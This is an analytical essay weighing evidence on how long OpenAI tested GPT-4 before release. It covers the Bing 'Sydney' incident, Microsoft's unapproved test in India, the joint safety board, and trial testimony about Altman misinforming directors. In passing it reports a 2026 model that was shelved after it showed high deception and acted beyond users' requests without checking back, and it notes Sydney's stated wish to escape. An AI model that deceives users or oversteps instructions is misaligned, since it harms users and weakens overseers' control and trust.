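If the eight sources are right, testers had much less time in 2025 than in 2023. But "from six months to days" compares GPT-4's six months, which included all the retraining and product work, with the time evaluators had for their tests in 2025. For the outside experts, a fairer comparison is the "several months" they had access to early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's own adversarial testing of the finished model, GPT-4-launch, also took place days before the 2023 release.

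Elapsed time is a poor measure of testing in other ways too. OpenAI wrote that outside testing of GPT-4o in 2024 started with early checkpoints during development, so counting from the end of training would miss some of it. By 2025, there were also more specialist testing organisations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and three independent laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, on testing for key risks, and it cited its o3 system card as one place where it reported such findings. Experienced testers with prepared tests can do more in a week than new recruits with little guidance, but they would still do more in two months, and some problems appear only after long use.

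By 2026, companies had offered clearer examples of restraint than GPT-4's six months. On 7 April that year, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems for a broad release to be responsible. It instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. The objection about product work has little force here, because customers would have paid for the same ability that made the model dangerous. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in *TIME*, describes leading companies as increasingly restricting access to their most capable models.

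OpenAI's clearest case of holding back a model came on 28 September 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed later that day that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

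Even this decision was partly commercial, since few customers want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI had a planned date and abandoned it, and after the newspaper reported both facts, the company confirmed the decision and gave a specific reason. OpenAI has never named an earlier date on which it would otherwise have released GPT-4.

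## Reports of commercial pressure around the release

The best-known account of OpenAI as a company in a hurry is "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Karen Hao, a technology journalist, and Charlie Warzel. *The Atlantic* published it in November 2023, days after OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman. Hao and Warzel spoke to ten current and former employees, and Willison noted that they also drew on research for a book Hao was writing.

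Hao and Warzel reported that many members of OpenAI's alignment team were uncomfortable with how quickly the company had launched GPT-4 and how widely the model had spread into other products. They thought the safety work they had done was insufficient. The team's job included getting models to follow instructions and to stop producing toxic or invented text, so these employees had probably done some of the work that OpenAI counted in its six months.

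The employees are unnamed, and readers can't tell how many of the ten belonged to the alignment team. Hao and Warzel also wrote that a growing number of people on that team feared more advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Someone with that fear might have objected to GPT-4 even after a year of safety work. But staff who stayed until the launch could judge the last months of the work, which Nathan Labenz missed because he stopped testing in October.

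Hao and Warzel described Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as increasingly worried while Altman and Greg Brockman encouraged more commercialisation. In March 2023, Sutskever explained to *Fortune* why OpenAI thought it appropriate to release GPT-4. He may have become worried later, or kept his doubts private at the time.

### The decision to launch ChatGPT

In *Empire of AI* (May 2025), Hao reports that a false rumour about Anthropic led OpenAI's executives to release ChatGPT in November 2022. They used the older GPT-3.5 because they did not want to wait until they had turned GPT-4 into a chatbot. OpenAI and Altman did not cooperate with the book, so Hao had to reconstruct the executives' reasoning from other sources.

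The *Wall Street Journal* had reported almost two years earlier, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Such short notice to a partner that had invested billions of dollars fits Hao's description of a hurried decision.

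If Hao is right, OpenAI was willing to let a competitor determine its release schedule, which is hard to reconcile with its stated worry about acceleration risk. But her account also implies that GPT-4 was not ready for the public as a chatbot in November 2022, even though Labenz had been talking to a version of it since August. Executives who rushed out an older model because of a rumour would probably have chosen GPT-4 if they had thought they could launch it.

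That makes it less likely that OpenAI was holding back a finished GPT-4 during the first three months of the interval. It provides little evidence about the months from December to March, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that it spent six months working on the model.

### Bing gets GPT-4 first

Microsoft launched a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. A photograph in Mollman (2023) shows Altman speaking at the launch event. The chatbot was running on an early form of GPT-4, although Mollman described it as powered by ChatGPT.

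The chatbot soon began behaving erratically. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. At the time, Microsoft was letting only a limited set of people use it, according to Fortune (2023).

Mikhail Parakhin, who oversaw Bing at Microsoft, explained on Twitter how this could happen. In a long conversation, the model no longer distinguished who had said what and continued the pattern, so if someone had been arguing, it continued the argument. Most people exchanged one to three messages with the chatbot, and Parakhin wrote that Microsoft had discovered the problem with long conversations only recently. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

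In June 2023, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). The warning concerned a chatbot based on an unreleased version of the model (Dixit, 2023, *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses, but Microsoft went ahead.

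The haste was mainly Microsoft's, and OpenAI's warning to Microsoft is some of the better evidence that people at OpenAI thought GPT-4 needed more work before the public used it. The warning also weakens the argument that OpenAI would have released the model sooner if it had cared only about sales. An unreliable chatbot can embarrass the company that sells it, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to wait, just as it had both for post-training.

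The preview matters for the calendar too. OpenAI wrote that it had "waited over 6 months to deploy GPT-4", which is true of its own release. Whether the public as a whole waited that long depends on the day in August when training ended:

- If it ended on 31 August, Bing users got a form of GPT-4 after 160 days, or just over five months.
- If it ended on 1 August, they got it after 190 days, or just over six months.
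- The two cases divide at 7 August, exactly six months before the preview.

Unless training ended in the first week of August, some of the public used a form of GPT-4 before six months had passed. That version also lacked some of OpenAI's later training. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to have worked on GPT-4 for six months, but its claim to have kept the model from the public for that long needs qualification, because Microsoft probably released it sooner.

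### The test in India

Some users in India may have used GPT-4 even earlier. According to Futurism's *Beta Busted*, people there were complaining on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by late November 2022 about a Bing chatbot that behaved much as Sydney later did. Parakhin nevertheless wrote in early 2023 that the chatbot had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

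Those complaints do not show whether users in November 2022 were talking to an old model, a new one or a mixture of the two. In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". Parakhin wrote that the first version used Turing-Megatron, a language model Microsoft had helped build, and that the version launched in February used the best model OpenAI had produced so far. He described the changes in between as "all gradual iterations".

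The claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing before the model's release became public in June 2024, when the *New York Times* interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. The NZ Herald carried an early version of the story. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not first get approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

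Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

In a letter to Altman dated 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote, citing the *New York Times*, that Microsoft had initially denied the test but had since admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. They asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its review process as a result. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the admission after a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026, but the letter shows that Microsoft had already made it by August 2024.

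The central fact is fairly certain, because Microsoft admitted it and had no obvious reason to do so falsely. Other details are less certain. In the *New Yorker* investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz called the model "an early version of ChatGPT", according to extracts in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. Madhyamam's summary of the same investigation calls it GPT-4. The two descriptions don't strictly match, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, but the first may be loose wording for an early GPT-4 with a chat interface. Madhyamam's summary also says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leaders did not know about it. Those statements are hard to reconcile unless only lower-ranking staff knew, or the first refers to OpenAI's later warning about the Bing preview.

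The number of users also matters, because a brief experiment on a small share of searches would be very different from the open release of a chatbot. Neither Kokotajlo's account nor the lawmakers' letter gives that number.

Microsoft ran the test, so it is mainly evidence about Microsoft. It also contradicts a strict reading of the claim that GPT-4 was kept from the public for six months, because late November was less than four months after training ended. OpenAI's reaction is more awkward for the company. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there at the time, told the *New Yorker* that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored". Hilton and Kokotajlo had signed the same open letter calling for more protection for whistleblowers, so they were allies, but Hilton was criticizing events at his own workplace on the record.

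### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described the safety board in a statement for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates the statement to 26 October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the process in 2021 and used it to review several advanced models, including GPT-4.

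Shaw's 2024 statement differs slightly. He said "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4. This could be the same process under an earlier name. But Shaw said it in the same reply as the denial that Microsoft later withdrew, so the records of the review would be better evidence.

If Shaw was right about the approval, the Bing preview passed the joint process around the time OpenAI was reportedly warning Microsoft that the model needed more training. Either the reviewers thought the risks were acceptable despite the warning, or the warning never reached them. Kokotajlo complained more generally that OpenAI's safety procedures, including this one, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

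Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, published a book about Altman in 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Farrow and Marantz also reported in the *New Yorker* that Altman had told directors the safety board had approved features when it had not approved all of them.

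Hagey's and the *New Yorker*'s accounts of OpenAI damage its reputation for caution more than anything Microsoft did in India. The directors were supposed to oversee Altman on behalf of the nonprofit that controlled the company. If he gave them wrong information about safety approvals, they could not judge whether OpenAI was making good use of the six months before release.

Even so, both accounts are compatible with Microsoft's statement that the safety board reviewed GPT-4, because the board could have approved the model but not yet two extra features. "Winter 2022" presumably means the end of the year, since OpenAI was still training GPT-4 until August. The board therefore had time to approve the two features before the release in March, or OpenAI could have dropped them. Even if the statement about approvals was false, that wouldn't show that the safety work took less than six months.

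Hagey also reports that Altman failed to tell the directors about the Indian test. According to the *New Yorker*, an employee took Tasha McCauley, another director, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing.

Toner's relations with Altman had broken down. She told a podcast in 2024 that he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for the directors' concerns, and that the four who fired him had stopped believing him. According to Fortune (2024), she also said that *Decoding Intentions*, the paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, had enraged Altman, and that he then lied to other directors to try to remove her. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Because Toner was part of the dispute, it would be better to have documents as well as her recollection.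 Documents could settle her claim about how many features the safety board approved.

The replies from OpenAI and Altman have been more general than the allegations. When the *New York Times* published Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was important. Altman told the *New Yorker*, according to Tech Brew, that his "vibes" differ from much traditional thinking about AI safety. Neither reply establishes how many features the safety board had approved.

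### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Some of the people involved testified in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He owned a competing AI business, so he had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony closest to the disputed approvals. In a video deposition played on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth.

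Murati was running a rival company when she testified, but she also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him, Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, eight months after releasing GPT-4. McCauley named it when she gave similar testimony about Altman and the lawyers. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, she said the dispute was about whether the model needed a safety review before "its launch in India". GPT-4 Turbo cannot have been the model Microsoft tested there in 2022. Either the report combines two episodes, or there was a separate dispute about a later Indian launch.

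The testimony is therefore indirect evidence about the interval. If Altman misinformed Murati about a safety review in 2023, it is more plausible that he misinformed the directors about one in 2022, but the testimony does not show that he did. It is also not evidence of how long or how well OpenAI worked on GPT-4.

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and Sutskever to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the directors about GPT-4's safety approvals.
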